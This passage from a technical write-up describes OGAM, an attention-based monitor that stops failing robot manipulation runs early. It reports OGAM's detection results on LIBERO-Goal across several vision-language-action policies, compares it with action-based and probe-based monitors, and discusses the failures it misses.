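Here a_p is the share of attention on patch p, and c_po is the fraction of that patch covered by object o. OGAM groups these shares into four signals: the objects named in the instruction, the strongest competing object, all other objects, and the gripper. For "put the bowl on the plate", the bowl might have 0.30 of the attention and the plate 0.10, so the first signal is 0.40. If the stove has 0.15 and no other unnamed object has more, the second signal is 0.15. OGAM takes the square root of each signal so that a single large share doesn't dominate.

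The monitor compares these signals with those from one successful run of the same task. Robots don't always work at the same speed, so it uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses time to find the best match while keeping events in order. One score measures whether the run so far resembles the beginning of the successful run, and the other measures whether the complete sequence has appeared. A robot that freezes halfway can do well on the first score, but the second eventually reveals the problem.

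OGAM stops the robot if either score is unusually bad for three seconds in a row. It ignores the first two seconds, so it can't stop a run before the fifth. Darwish and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs alone, aiming to stop about 5% of them by mistake. They tested it on LIBERO-Goal, with a limit of 20 seconds per run:

| Policy | Failures caught | Successes stopped by mistake | Median stopping time |
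|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 58/67 | 3/63 | 10.3 s |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 13/15 | 5/115 | 9.6 s |
| UniVLA | 24/25 | 3/105 | 11.5 s |
| π0.5 | 11/11 | 5/119 | 5.0 s |

Some of the false alarms came from runs in which attention moved from the gripper to the target a second earlier than in the successful example, because the monitor penalises early shifts as well as late ones.

Darwish and colleagues also applied the same stopping rule to other signals. The table shows the percentage of failures caught:

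| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGAM | 87 | 87 | 96 | 100 |
| Attention to the named objects only | 51 | 53 | 40 | 82 |
| The robot's actions, with time warping | 72 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Agreement between successive action chunks | – | 93 | 88 | 82 |
| Probe of internal activations, trained on failures | 73 | 100 | 80 | 82 |

Checking whether a policy attends to the right object is a poor way to detect failures by itself. Much of OGAM's performance comes from comparing the order of events with that in a successful run, and the robot's actions contain most of the same information. Across the four policies, OGAM caught 106 of 118 failures, and the monitor based on actions caught about 96. Almost all of the difference came from OpenVLA.

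The comparison doesn't include a simple time limit. A run that continues long after successful runs have usually finished is probably failing, so a time limit could catch many failures, though later than OGAM does. OGAM's main benefit is therefore how early it stops failing runs.

The test conditions also favored the monitor, because the objects were always in the same places and the failures came from rewording familiar instructions. The simulator supplied the objects' outlines, but using a segmentation model for everything except the gripper lowered detection by at most five points. Darwish and colleagues haven't tested OGAM on a real robot.

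### Failures that look normal

In most of the failures that OGAM missed, the policy attended to the right object but the gripper failed to grasp it. A monitor that adds up attention per object can't distinguish a good grip from one that is a centimetre off.

A monitor based on attention could also miss a policy that attends to the right object but acts on another cue. When objects were moved, blocking π0.5's direct pathway from the instruction greatly raised its success but barely changed the action tokens' attention to the object. A monitor using that attention would have received nearly the same signal with the pathway intact, when the policy usually failed, as with it blocked, when the policy succeeded much more often.

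OGAM might still detect the mistake later. π0.5's action tokens attend mostly to the area near the gripper, so the competing object's share of attention should rise once the arm reaches the wrong object. But by then the arm's position would also reveal the error. Gradient weighting might allow earlier detection if the moved object had little influence on the action, but testing that would require running OGAM on scenes with swapped objects.

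A monitor can also use internal signals other than attention. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj et al., 2026) uses simple probes of π0.5's internal activations to detect when a run goes off course. The probes matched or outperformed monitors based on separate vision-language models, in simulation and on real robots. Activations can include information the action tokens receive from the instruction, which a map of attention to the image leaves out.
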